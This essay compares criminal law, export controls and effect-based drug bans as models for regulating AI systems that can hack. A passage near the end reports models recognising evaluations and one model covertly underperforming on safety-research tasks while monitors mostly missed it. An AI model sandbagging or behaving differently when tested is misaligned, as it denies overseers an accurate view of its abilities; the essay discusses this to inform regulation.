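Some European authorities already have powers that would be hard to defend in the United States. The European Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the market under the AI Act, and English courts have convicted a man for merely possessing gun designs. Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, in 2022, and a court there convicted him of money laundering in 2024.

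A narrow European ban on publishing a dangerous model would therefore be more likely to survive in court than an American one. However, an American website could keep offering the same file to Europeans. If a European government asked an American court to enforce its ban, the website could raise the First Amendment in its defence.

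## How well have criminal law and export controls restrained malware and hacking tools?

Malware is software that damages computers, locks their files or spies on their users. People have long been able to write it at home and copy it for free. Criminal law punishes people who break into computers and, in many countries, people who make or supply tools for doing so. Export controls require companies to get a licence before selling certain hacking products abroad. The best-measured police operations cut one kind of attack by a fifth to two-fifths, but for three months at most. Export controls and sanctions have badly hurt a few spyware companies, but the number of known spyware companies and investors has kept rising.

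### Defenders need the same tools

Security firms break into their clients' computers, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A program that guesses passwords is as useful to an administrator looking for weak ones as to a thief. Lawmakers can punish only unauthorized break-ins, but if they also punish making and supplying the tools, they need some way to avoid punishing defenders.

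American law mostly takes the first course. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 and last amended it in 2008, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Limits Application of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*. The act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to damage one deliberately with malicious code, but not, in general, to write or own a hacking tool. Its weakness is that a good motive is no defence, so a researcher who tests a company's system uninvited and reports a flaw may commit the same offence as a thief.

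The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy for cases* (2022) explains that people who are allowed to see data do not break the law by looking at them for a forbidden purpose. A year after the ruling, the government told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* says that researchers must try to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw and then extorts money from the owner. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that a company can still sue a researcher in civil court.

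Article 6 of the Convention on Cybercrime, which countries began signing in Budapest in 2001, also covers hacking tools, though members may opt out of most of the article. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the convention records that the drafters debated at length which programs to include. If the article covered only programs designed exclusively for crime, prosecutors could hardly ever prove a case, but if it covered every program a criminal could use, only the supplier's intentions would separate a crime from ordinary business. The drafters settled on programs designed or adapted "primarily" for committing an offence. A prosecutor must also prove a direct intention that somebody use the program for crime, and the article exempts tools for authorised testing.

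Britain's offence covers any kind of tool. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, set out in *Computer misuse offences*, forbids people to make or supply any article intending that someone use it for a computer crime. It also forbids them to supply an article that they believe is "likely" to be used that way, even if they don't want it to be. After Parliament passed the provision in 2006, many in the security industry feared that it would cover their research tools, and the government issued guidelines in response, as Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports.

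The Crown Prosecution Service's current guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool has wide legitimate use and who received it. A supplier who gave it to a closed list of vetted professionals is in a better position than one who posted it openly. Suspecting that someone will misuse the tool does not amount to believing it, and possession alone is not an offence. The CyberUp campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argues that researchers will be safe only if Parliament changes the law.

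### A German professor's website

Germany introduced its own tool offence, section 202c of the criminal code, in August 2007. It punishes people who prepare a computer crime by making or supplying programs "whose purpose" is to commit one. Within six weeks, a computer magazine had filed a criminal complaint against the government's IT security agency, which had promoted a well-known password-cracking program (Feil Rechtsanwälte, *Hacker-Paragraph*, 2007).

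The manager of a security firm and a computer science professor in Berlin were among those who challenged the law in the constitutional court. Some of the programs the firm used to test its clients' networks came from anonymous hacker forums, and their authors had probably written them for crime. The professor gave security tools to his students and posted the tools on his website, where anyone could download them. He knew that a few students had used them to break into other people's computers.

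In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) declined to hear complaints about section 202c of the Criminal Code because, properly read, the law did not threaten the complainants' work. The court held that a program falls under section 202c only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of committing the computer crimes the section covers, and only if that intention shows outwardly. Dual-use tools are therefore outside the offence, even if they are especially suitable for crime. The security firm in the case could also obtain real malware to test a client's system with the client's consent, because it was not preparing a crime.

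The professor would have been at greater legal risk in Britain. He had posted the tools openly and knew about past misuse, so a prosecutor could argue that he believed further misuse was likely. The tools' wide legitimate use would probably have protected him, but he would have had to rely on the prosecutor's judgement. He would be safe under the Budapest Convention's own wording, because he did not intend anyone to commit a crime.

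The narrower tests protect research, but they also make it hard to convict a seller who calls a program a testing tool and asks buyers no questions, because the prosecutor needs evidence of what the seller had in mind. Advertisements or messages to customers may provide that evidence, but a careful seller will leave little of it.

Once a tool has done damage, prosecutors can charge people for the damage instead of for the tool. One English teenager built an attack program, used it himself and sold its use to others, who together carried out about 1.7 million attacks. He admitted unauthorised access, impairing computers and concealing criminal property, and the Court of Appeal reduced his sentence to 21 months. The maximum prison sentence is ten years for impairing a computer and two years for the British tool offence. The tool offence is most useful before anyone has carried out an attack,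 but that is also when it is hardest to prove.

### Joining the Budapest Convention

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until legitimate users cannot get through. Because researchers can count these attacks, they are an unusually good test of whether computer-crime law deters offenders.

Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang studied attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Twenty-three of the countries had signed the convention, 12 of them with reservations. A summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017) reports that enforcing the convention reduced attacks by 11.8% on average, and by as much as 68.7% in countries that enforced it without reservations.

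Countries with reservations saw no decline. The reservation about preserving stored computer data for other countries mattered in particular, because investigators often need such data to follow an attacker across a border. Hui and his colleagues infer that attackers care whether countries cooperate.

Attacks on countries outside the convention increased, apparently because some attackers switched targets instead of giving up. Suppose two countries each suffer 100 attacks and one of them joins the convention. If six of those attacks shift to the other country, the member suffers 94 and the non-member 106. The member has 11% fewer attacks than its neighbour, but the total has not changed. The convention's effect on attacks worldwide may therefore be much smaller than the headline figure. Countries also choose whether to join, and those that took cybercrime seriously enough to sign may have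 been improving their defences at the same time.

### Attacks for hire

Most people who want to knock someone offline don't know how, so they rent the attack from a website called a booter for perhaps $10 or $20 a month. Many customers are young gamers who want to disconnect an opponent. Running a booter is illegal in most countries, but in 2014 operators told researchers that they weren't worried about the police.

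*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured what happened when the police did act. The study used decoy servers to count one common type of attack and modelled the weekly total from June 2016 to April 2019. The model allowed for the upward trend, and for the time of year and the date of Easter because attacks rise in the school holidays. Whenever attacks fell well below the predicted number, the researchers looked for an event that could explain the drop.

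| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its market for attack services (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man linked to vDOS, a large service (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest service (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| American court sentences an author of Mirai, a tool behind record attacks, amid other police action (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
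| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

Researchers using this method can mistake a coincidence for an effect, because some of the many arrests and court cases in those years would have fallen near a dip by chance. Differences between countries make the link more believable. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but not significantly in Russia, whose citizens have little reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

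Closing a marketplace produced the longest-lasting fall. HackForums had a section where customers could find and compare services, which its owner shut after a phone call from an FBI agent. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members but closed in April 2018. After Webstresser was shut down, its customers found other suppliers and the market recovered within weeks. The effect of the FBI's December 2018 operation lasted longer because it removed two of the three largest services at once. The third ended up with about 60% of the market.

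The decoys did not record some of the recovery. From March 2019 the services' own published totals grew again while the decoy figures stayed fairly flat. Collier and colleagues think operators had switched to a type of attack that the decoys do not record.

### Advertisements that warned teenagers

The cheapest intervention in the study was a set of Google advertisements that Britain's National Crime Agency ran from late December 2017 to June 2018. They appeared when young people in Britain searched for attack services, and they explained that such attacks are illegal.

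Attacks on British targets stopped growing. On an index that starts at 100 for both countries, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. British attacks began to climb again a couple of months after the advertisements ended. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

The comparison assumes that many attackers choose victims in their own country, which is plausible for quarrels between gamers. It also rests on a single British campaign, and later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Still, no other event in the study explains why attacks levelled off only in Britain. Collier and colleagues believe the advertisements worked by correcting a widespread belief that these attacks are harmless and practically legal. The advertisements kept new customers out and probably did little to change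 the minds of existing ones.

### Two waves of seizures

In December 2022 the FBI, with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 attack services, about half of those operating. It seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. British police also set up fake services that warned anyone who registered. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, had unusually good data on the results because they hosted the page that replaced the seized sites. Some of the researchers had also helped the police choose the targets.

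Of the 48 services in the first wave, 23 never returned. One operator offered his source code for sale, and another advertised for programming work. The other 25 services came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but they attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than before.

Attacks fell in all four of the researchers' data sources. One network of decoys recorded a drop from about 45,000 to 25,000 attacks a week, and another a drop from 80,000 to 40,000. The security company Netscout saw attacks of the type most associated with these services fall from about 100,000 to 70,000. The services' own counts, which are far higher, fell from 55 million to 45 million. After allowing for trend and season, the modelled reduction is around 40% in the decoy data and around 15% in the other two sources.

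*Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that attacks returned within about six weeks, sometimes exceeding their earlier level. The temporary fall may have been partly seasonal, since attacks had also dropped around the previous Christmas in two of the four sources.

The second wave had no measurable effect on the number of attacks. All 11 services that lost an address returned. Nine of them had lost one before, and these now needed a median of one hour to get a newly registered address working. Operators had also begun to move out of reach of American law, as the share of addresses registered through American companies fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second.

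Vu and colleagues found that the two biggest services, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves. New small services made up for those that had closed. At least a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one, so many customers already knew where else to go. Similarly, only pursuing every new merchant account drove out sellers of counterfeit software.

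The customers' opinion of the risk did change. Five years earlier, users of HackForums had mocked the British police as incompetent. Now they discussed the fear of arrest, and few still claimed that the services were legal. This change may matter in the long run, but it had not reduced the number of attacks by mid-2023, when the data end. Police seized another 27 services in December 2024.

### Export controls on intrusion software

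Criminal law does little about spyware companies that sell to governments, because their customers are often the police. Export controls seemed better suited to them. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty countries, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control, but each country decides for itself which licences to grant.

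In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added to their export control list products for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defences to extract data or change how the device works. Human rights groups had documented sales of such products to governments that used them against dissidents. The entry also covered technology for developing intrusion software, which caused problems. It excluded the software itself, partly so that a traveller with an infected laptop would not count as an exporter.

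The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015. Security researchers protested that someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might need a licence to explain it to that company, and that a multinational might need one to send a testing tool to its own office abroad. After receiving more than 200 comments, the department abandoned the draft and reopened negotiations. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to security incidents.

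The researchers prevailed, but the American rule did not appear until October 2021, eight years after the international agreement. It lets companies export most of these products without a licence. Companies still need one for many government customers, for certain countries, and for any buyer they have reason to think will break into systems without permission.

The European Union's 2021 export regulation is broader because it can cover surveillance products that are not on any control list, if the authorities warn the exporter that the buyer may use them for repression or serious violations of human rights. If an exporter's own checks point to such a use, the exporter must tell the authorities.

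How much export controls prevent depends on the officials who issue licences. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general export licence and revoked it only in 2016, the year after leaked files revealed sales to governments such as Sudan's. The company then needed approval for each sale outside the EU. Spyware sellers and buyers keep their business secret, so there is no equivalent of the attack counts, and nobody knows how many sales licence refusals, or the fear of them, have prevented.

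### NSO Group

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying it with American technology without a licence. That month Israel, whose defence ministry approves NSO's exports, reportedly cut the number of countries where Israeli companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. In August 2022 NSO dismissed about 100 of its roughly 700 employees, and its chief executive stepped down. The US listing probably contributed a good deal to NSO's troubles, but newspapers had also exposed its customers a few months earlier, and Apple was suing it.

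WhatsApp sued the spyware company NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. In December 2024 a federal judge in California found NSO liable, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so a law written to punish hackers also worked against a company that supplied hacking tools. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. That October the judge reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation, but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. The order may cost NSO more than the damages, since phone spyware that cannot access WhatsApp is worth much less to customers. NSO argued that the order threatened its existence, and appealed.

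The same month, a group of American investors took control of NSO. The Entity List restricts what Americans may supply to a company, but it did not prevent the investors from buying NSO.

### More vendors and more investors

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has compiled the best public count of the spyware business. The first edition, in 2024, listed 49 vendors and 95 investors, along with their subsidiaries, suppliers and partners. An update in 2025 added 4 vendors and 34 investors. Twenty of the new investors were American, which brought the number of American investors to 31, the most of any country.

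Part of the increase may come from better research, because the Atlantic Council can count only companies that leave traces in public records. The count also does not measure how many phones these companies broke into. But if controls had made the business unattractive, investors should have been leaving, and the count shows no sign of that.

Sanctions on one vendor had a visible but brief effect. In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned people and companies behind Intellexa, whose Predator spyware resembles Pegasus. The security company Recorded Future saw Predator's activity fall, then reported new servers within six months. Governments also object to different vendors. In 2025 US immigration authorities revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli competitor of NSO.

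Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on rules for the market in commercial hacking tools. In April 2025, more than twenty governments backed its code of practice, which calls for states to control both their exports and their own use of such tools. The code is voluntary, and Israel, home to several leading vendors, was not among its first supporters. Its most useful idea may be that governments should buy more selectively, since they buy most of this spyware.

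### When a model can build the tool

As of 2026, AI systems can find software vulnerabilities and carry out much of an intrusion with little human help, and open-weight models are only months behind. Until recently, unskilled attackers had to buy a tool or hire a service, and police could seize the website or arrest the seller. Attackers who get the same help from a model on their own computer do not have to buy from anyone. They may still need things a model cannot supply, such as large amounts of internet capacity or a way to collect a ransom, so police would have some opportunities to intervene.

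Hacking tool offences fit general models badly. A good coding model is not "primarily" designed for crime, and under the German court's test the offence would not cover it, however well it could hack. The same test could cover someone who fine-tuned a model for break-ins and advertised it to criminals, because the purpose would be obvious. A seller who described the same model as a security testing tool would be much harder to convict.

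Britain's test of likely misuse has the opposite problem. Suppose one downloader in 10,000 would use a model for a computer crime. If 100 people download it, the chance that at least one of them commits such a crime is about 1%. With 100,000 downloads, it is practically 100%. Anyone who publishes a popular model could then be said to believe that a crime is likely, even though each user is no more likely to commit one than before. Prosecutors would presumably not charge the publisher of a useful model, but her protection would come from the guidance rather than the statute.

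Export controls would affect a company that sold a hacking model to foreign governments. Officials could make it apply for licences, and like NSO, it would have suppliers, investors and customers to lose. Officials could do little if the same model were released as a free download, because the Wassenaar controls do not apply to software in the public domain.

Countries that shelter attackers limit what criminal law and export controls can do. The Budapest Convention seems to have worked only where governments agreed to help one another's investigators, and the Webstresser arrests had little effect in Russia. A spyware company in such a country has to find buyers abroad, who may fear sanctions or exposure. But someone there can publish an AI model without finding any buyers, and people in every other country can download it the same day.

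## Can a law forbid what a thing does instead of naming the thing?

Laws on hacking tools mostly depend on what the author or seller meant a program to do. Drug laws face a different problem, because some makers openly design synthetic drugs to get around the wording of a ban. These drugs, called new psychoactive substances, imitate a controlled drug but aren't on the list of banned substances. Since 2010 several countries have responded by banning any substance that affects the mind, whatever its chemistry. A capability-based rule for AI would similarly cover every model that can do some dangerous thing, including one that a hobbyist had trained cheaply at home.

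### Why lists fall behind

Many drugs work by attaching to receptors, proteins on nerve cells that normally respond to the body's own chemical signals. A chemist can often change a small part of the molecule without stopping it from attaching. The new drug has much the same effect but is legally a different substance, so people can sell it until the government adds it to the list of banned drugs.

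In Britain, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had to gather evidence of harm before ministers listed a drug. *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Deen, Claridge and colleagues, 2021) reports that chemists were already altering the molecule while the council worked. From 2011 ministers could impose temporary bans, but they still had to identify the compound and show some evidence of harm. Britain went through three rounds of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, in five years, each stronger than the last (Reuter and Pardo, 2016, *Can new psychoactive substances be regulated effectively?*).

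### Four ways to write a ban

The oldest method of drug control is to list each substance by name. Nearly every country that signed the United Nations drug conventions keeps such a list. Anyone can check it, so sellers and courts know exactly what is illegal.

A second method is to ban a chemical family by describing a core structure and the changes that a chemist might make at particular positions. Germany adopted this method in November 2016 for three families, including synthetic cannabinoids. *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level* (Kühnl, Aydin and colleagues, 2022) describes how drug makers responded. In July 2019 Germany widened its definition of the cannabinoid family, which covered side chains with a ring of five to seven atoms. A month later the authorities seized a herbal mixture containing a compound with a four-atom ring. Germany closed that gap in July 2020, but a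 test purchase that same month turned up a compound whose ring was attached in a way the law did not cover. Another amendment followed in 2021, and more new substances appeared soon afterwards. But seizures suggest that fewer of the substances on the German market now fall outside every law, so the makers seem to be running out of ways to avoid the bans.

Lawmakers have done the same with opioids. In 2018 the United States temporarily banned all substances that differ from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. Britain has a family definition for nitazenes, another group of very strong opioids. The UK government's *Government response to the ACMD's sixth addendum advice on nitazenes* (2025) shows how much updating such a definition needs.

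The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 takes a third approach, comparing new drugs with banned ones. It covers a substance meant for human consumption if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two most restricted categories. The substance must also have a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The act gives no measure of similarity, so expert witnesses can disagree in good faith.

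That vagueness was at issue in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). McFadden had supplied a shop in Virginia with "bath salts", stimulant powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. The trial judge did not tell the jury that McFadden had to know he was dealing with a controlled substance. The Supreme Court held that the government must prove this knowledge. It can show either that the seller knew the law banned the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he believed it was legal. A seller who understands the chemistry can therefore go to prison even if he thinks he has found a loophole, but the law does not reach a seller who has neither kind of knowledge. The court thought this requirement reduced the risk of convicting people who had no fair warning.

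Ireland introduced the fourth method in 2010, when it banned the sale of substances based on their effect on the mind. Britain followed in 2016. A chemist cannot avoid such a law by altering a molecule unless the change removes the effect customers are paying for.

### The British definition

Under the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, a substance is psychoactive if it can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It does not have to be new, synthetic or harmful.

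Taken alone, this definition covers coffee. The act therefore exempts alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, caffeine and ordinary food, along with medicines and drugs that another law already controls. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Psychoactive Substances*, these substances are exempt because other laws cover them or because their psychoactive effect is negligible. Alcohol's effect is not negligible, and the definition could not have worked without exempting it.

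The act also limits the offence according to the purpose of a sale. A seller commits it only if they know or suspect, or ought to know or suspect, that the substance is psychoactive. They must also know that somebody is likely to take it for that effect, or be reckless about whether somebody will. The offence therefore covers a shop that sells stimulants as "plant food" but not a florist whose roses improve a customer's mood. Possessing such a substance for personal use is legal outside prison, but ordering it from abroad is not.

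### Proving an effect without a human test

Before the act passed, the ACMD warned that only human experience could definitively establish that a substance was psychoactive, and that new drugs usually had no documented record of it. Giving an unknown powder to volunteers would be dangerous, so prosecutors rely on a substitute for human evidence.

A forensic laboratory first identifies the chemical. Another laboratory adds it to cells that carry particular receptors and tests whether it binds to them and makes them respond. An expert then gives an opinion on whether it could affect a person's mind. The targets in the government's testing strategy include the receptors that cannabis, heroin, ketamine and LSD-like drugs act on, and the transporters that stimulants affect (Santos, Guirguis and Davidson, 2020, *How preclinical studies have influenced novel psychoactive substance legislation in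 the UK*).

This test can miss drugs that are psychoactive and flag ones that are not. Mind Hacks' *The science of the Psychoactive Drugs Act* (2016) points out that salvia, a powerful hallucinogen, works through a receptor missing from the list. Epinastine, an ingredient of eye drops, strongly activates one of the listed receptors but does not enter the brain. The receptor list is part of the testing strategy, not the legal definition, so Mind Hacks goes too far in concluding that Britain had merely added a fixed list of effects to its fixed list of drugs, and that makers would work around both. Prosecutors can also use animal tests or published research, and they need to for nitrous oxide and solvents, which are poorly suited to cell tests.

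### Laughing gas and poppers

Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is used as an anaesthetic, a propellant for whipped cream and a party drug. In 2017 judges dismissed two prosecutions because they considered the gas an exempt medicine, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures*.

The Court of Appeal disagreed that November in *Chapman & Ors, R v (Rev 1)* (2017). The case concerned four people caught with nitrous oxide canisters made for whipping cream, one of whom had 13,800 in a storage unit. The judges held that a medicine has to benefit health, and that a court must consider how people use the product. Nitrous oxide is therefore a medicine when a dentist uses it, a catering supply in a kitchen, and an illegal drug when someone sells it in balloons at a festival.

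The defendants also offered a paper by David Nutt, a professor of neuropsychopharmacology, who argued that nobody had proved that the gas acts directly on the brain. Some of its effects might come from relaxed blood vessels, he wrote, and only a brain-scanning study of volunteers could settle this. The court refused to admit the paper, saying that the act does not distinguish direct from indirect effects and that the law does not require a controlled human study. A second appeal, *R v Rochester*, confirmed in 2018 that an indirect effect is enough.

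That ruling cast doubt on the legal status of poppers, or alkyl nitrites, which people inhale for a brief high. Many gay men use them as a sexual aid because they relax muscles. In 2016 the ACMD had advised that the act did not cover poppers, because they seemed to affect the mind only through blood vessels outside the brain's protective barrier. The minister responsible, Bradley (2016), accepted this and stopped considering an exemption. That reasoning no longer held after *Rochester*. In *Alkyl nitrites* (2024), the ACMD advised that the act now appeared to cover the sale of poppers for their psychoactive effects, though it knew of no prosecutions, and recommended an exemption. Shops had meanwhile kept selling poppers as room deodorisers and nail polish remover.

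### Is psychoactivity a workable legal idea?

Reuter and Pardo doubted that a law could ban drugs by their effects instead of by name. They argued that the definition was too broad to separate dangerous drugs from harmless ones, and that proving psychoactivity in court would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. They also objected that the maximum sentence is seven years however harmful the substance is. The government no longer needs evidence of harm to ban a substance, so a judge may have none.

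They seem to have been too pessimistic about proof. British courts have accepted expert opinion, and the defendants in *Chapman* did not dispute at trial that nitrous oxide was psychoactive. But that was an easy case, since people have been describing its effects for more than two centuries. With an unfamiliar powder, a jury might have little evidence except a laboratory graph and an expert's interpretation of it.

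Their objection about sentencing is harder to answer. Britain deals with it partly by naming substances later, once there is evidence of harm. Of the 32 new drugs that Deen and colleagues found in post-mortem reports, the government had since listed 23 individually. It also listed nitrous oxide in 2023. Banning drugs by their effects thus gives officials time to list them, and Britain still relies heavily on that list to match punishment to harm.

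### New Zealand's approval scheme

New Zealand let adults buy a stimulant called BZP, which became very popular, then banned it in 2008 after health officials established its harms. In July 2013, it tried to put the burden of proof on sellers by passing a law that let a company sell a new drug if it first showed that the drug posed a low risk.

The law did not define how low the risk had to be. Officials had to consider the drug's toxicity, its potential to kill or cause dependence, the risk to public health, the likelihood of misuse and its appeal to vulnerable people. They could assess only some of these in a laboratory. Some products stayed on sale under interim approvals until May 2014, when parliament cancelled the approvals after public protests. Parliament also stopped the regulator from using animal tests as evidence that a drug was safe. Other tests cost too much for a market of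 4.2 million people, so companies had little reason to apply. In April 2016 no one could yet legally sell anything under the scheme, so a law meant to create a regulated market had become a ban in practice.

### Rules on what a model can do

Governments and companies already use versions of all four methods for AI. The American order against DeepSeek names a company's products. A compute threshold defines a class of models by how developers made them. The EU's AI Act resembles the Analogue Act, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

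OpenAI's internal safety policy comes closest to a rule based on effects. Under its April 2025 version, a model posed "Critical" cyber risk if, given suitable tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI has given this rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI supported the rating in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The network had no planted weaknesses, but it had no active defenders either, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

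A test like this is more direct than a receptor test, because the model carries out an attack. Success is strong evidence of the capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose a model breaks into a network once in every 100 attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, whereas a criminal who makes 300 has a 95% chance. At $168 each, those 300 attempts would cost about $50,000. To define "capable", a law would have to specify how many attempts are allowed and how much money can be spent on them.

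OpenAI wrote its own threshold, runs its own tests and can change both, so outside checks like AISI's are important. British officials collect new drugs and commission tests on them. An AI institute could do the same with open-weight models by downloading them from hosting sites, but it could not test a model that somebody keeps at home. If the law instead required every developer to prove that a model was low-risk, as New Zealand required of drug sellers, a hobbyist probably couldn't pay for the work, though a large company could.

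Fair notice is harder to give for AI than for drugs. A chemist who copies a cannabinoid knows what effect customers want, but a developer may learn what a model can do only after other people have used it. If the law required actual knowledge, as in *McFadden*, developers would have a reason not to test their models. The British phrase "ought to know or suspect" would remove some of that incentive. But a court would struggle to decide what a hobbyist ought to have known unless there was a standard test that she could afford to run.

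Lawmakers would also need to exempt ordinary software, as the British drug law exempts coffee. A ban on software "capable of assisting a cyberattack" would cover every good coding assistant, as would a ban on weights that "may be used" to write malware. OpenAI's definition avoids most of this problem by including only models that can attack well-defended systems without human help. But security teams would want such a model too, so the law would still have to exempt some activities, as the British law does for healthcare and research.

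### Capabilities that change after the test

A drug's effects vary with the dose and the person, but a police laboratory can test the same molecule that is sold on the street. An AI model's abilities depend on what people add to it. A model that can only write text may be able to break into a network once someone connects it to hacking software, gives it better instructions or lets it work for longer. Further training can also add skills, so anyone testing an open-weight model has to estimate what a capable stranger could turn it into. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as good as possible at hacking and biology, and tested it. This gives a better estimate of the danger, but only for the training methods and tools that exist at the time.

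A chemical also behaves the same inside and outside a laboratory, but AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Models can also perform below their ability without saying so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in coding work presented as capabilities research, but about 10% when the same kind of work was presented as safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference. These were not tests of dangerous skills, and the Astra models did not hide their hacking ability from AISI. Still, a regulator could not safely treat a poor score as proof that a model was harmless.

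The AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models has a different weakness, because the standard rises as those models improve. By the time a hobbyist could match a large laboratory's dangerous model, the hobbyist's model might be too far behind the leaders to count as high-impact. A fixed threshold would still cover it, but as training became cheaper, more ordinary models would cross that threshold too, and lawmakers would have to raise it or keep adding exemptions.

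## What did the effect-based drug bans achieve?

Ireland and Britain banned the sale of mind-altering substances largely to stop head shops, which sold drug paraphernalia, from openly selling new psychoactive substances as "legal highs". The shops stopped within months, and fewer young adults took the drugs. But street dealers took over part of the trade, use in prisons remained high, and new substances kept appearing. The steepest fall in British deaths involving synthetic cannabinoids came only after China, a major producer, banned whole families of them.

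### Shops and websites

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) covers roughly the first two years of the British law. Six months after the law took effect in May 2016, police forces reported that 31 head shops had closed, 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs, and officers had made 492 arrests. Before the Act, 104 British websites sold the drugs on the open internet. Seventeen moved to other EU countries, and by August 2017 only three of the rest were still active.

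Much of this happened before the Act began. One police officer said that 14 of the 24 shops in his area had closed before anyone could deliver a warning letter. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, earlier enforcement had ended nearly all shop sales. Northern Ireland did this under consumer protection rules. The threat of the Act may have persuaded some owners to close, but ordinary trading law could evidently close shops too.

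Street dealers replaced some of the shops. In Manchester, dealers appeared near former head shops almost as soon as the Act took effect, and those who sold heroin and crack began selling synthetic cannabinoids too. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, the share of users who had last bought from a shop fell from 25% to 13%, while the share who had bought from a stranger rose from 2% to 8%. The comparison is imperfect because the later survey also counted purchases of nitrous oxide.

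### Use in the general population

Among people aged 16 to 24, the share who had taken a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 2.6% in 2015/16 to 1.2% in 2016/17, or from about 162,000 people to 75,000. The share stayed at 1.2% the following year. The Home Office doubts that users had merely become less willing to admit taking the substances, because the fall came among people who also admitted taking other illegal drugs. It thinks higher prices and the loss of the shops are more likely reasons.

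The Act probably contributed, but the survey had covered these drugs for only two years before it, which is too short to reveal an earlier trend. Doctors' calls to the National Poisons Information Service suggest that a decline had already begun. Calls about new psychoactive substances fell by 31% in the year before the Act and by 69% in the year after it. Britain also listed many synthetic cannabinoids under its older, stricter drug law in December 2016.

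Nitrous oxide was an exception. About 9% of 16- to 24-year-olds reported using it in each of the two surveys after the Act, compared with 7.6% in 2013/14, but the increase was not statistically significant. Its legal use in kitchens may explain why the ban had so little effect.

### Ireland's two laws

Ireland had far more of these shops for its size. In *Headshop legislation and changes in national addiction treatment data*, Dillon (2017) records that their number peaked at 102 in May 2010 and fell to 10 by October. By the end of the year, none of the remaining shops was selling the drugs.

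*Head shops and new psychoactive substances* (Smyth, 2021) reviews the evidence on what followed, much of it from studies Smyth led. Smyth, a psychiatrist, discloses that he campaigned for action against the shops. Treatment for problems with these drugs fell by almost half over two years, while treatment for other drugs did not show a similar change. Use among 15- to 24-year-olds fell by 80% between 2010 and 2014. Trinity College Dublin's *Trinity research suggests head shop closures reduced drug harm* reports that drug-related emergency admissions to general hospitals were almost a third lower in 2012 than in early 2010.

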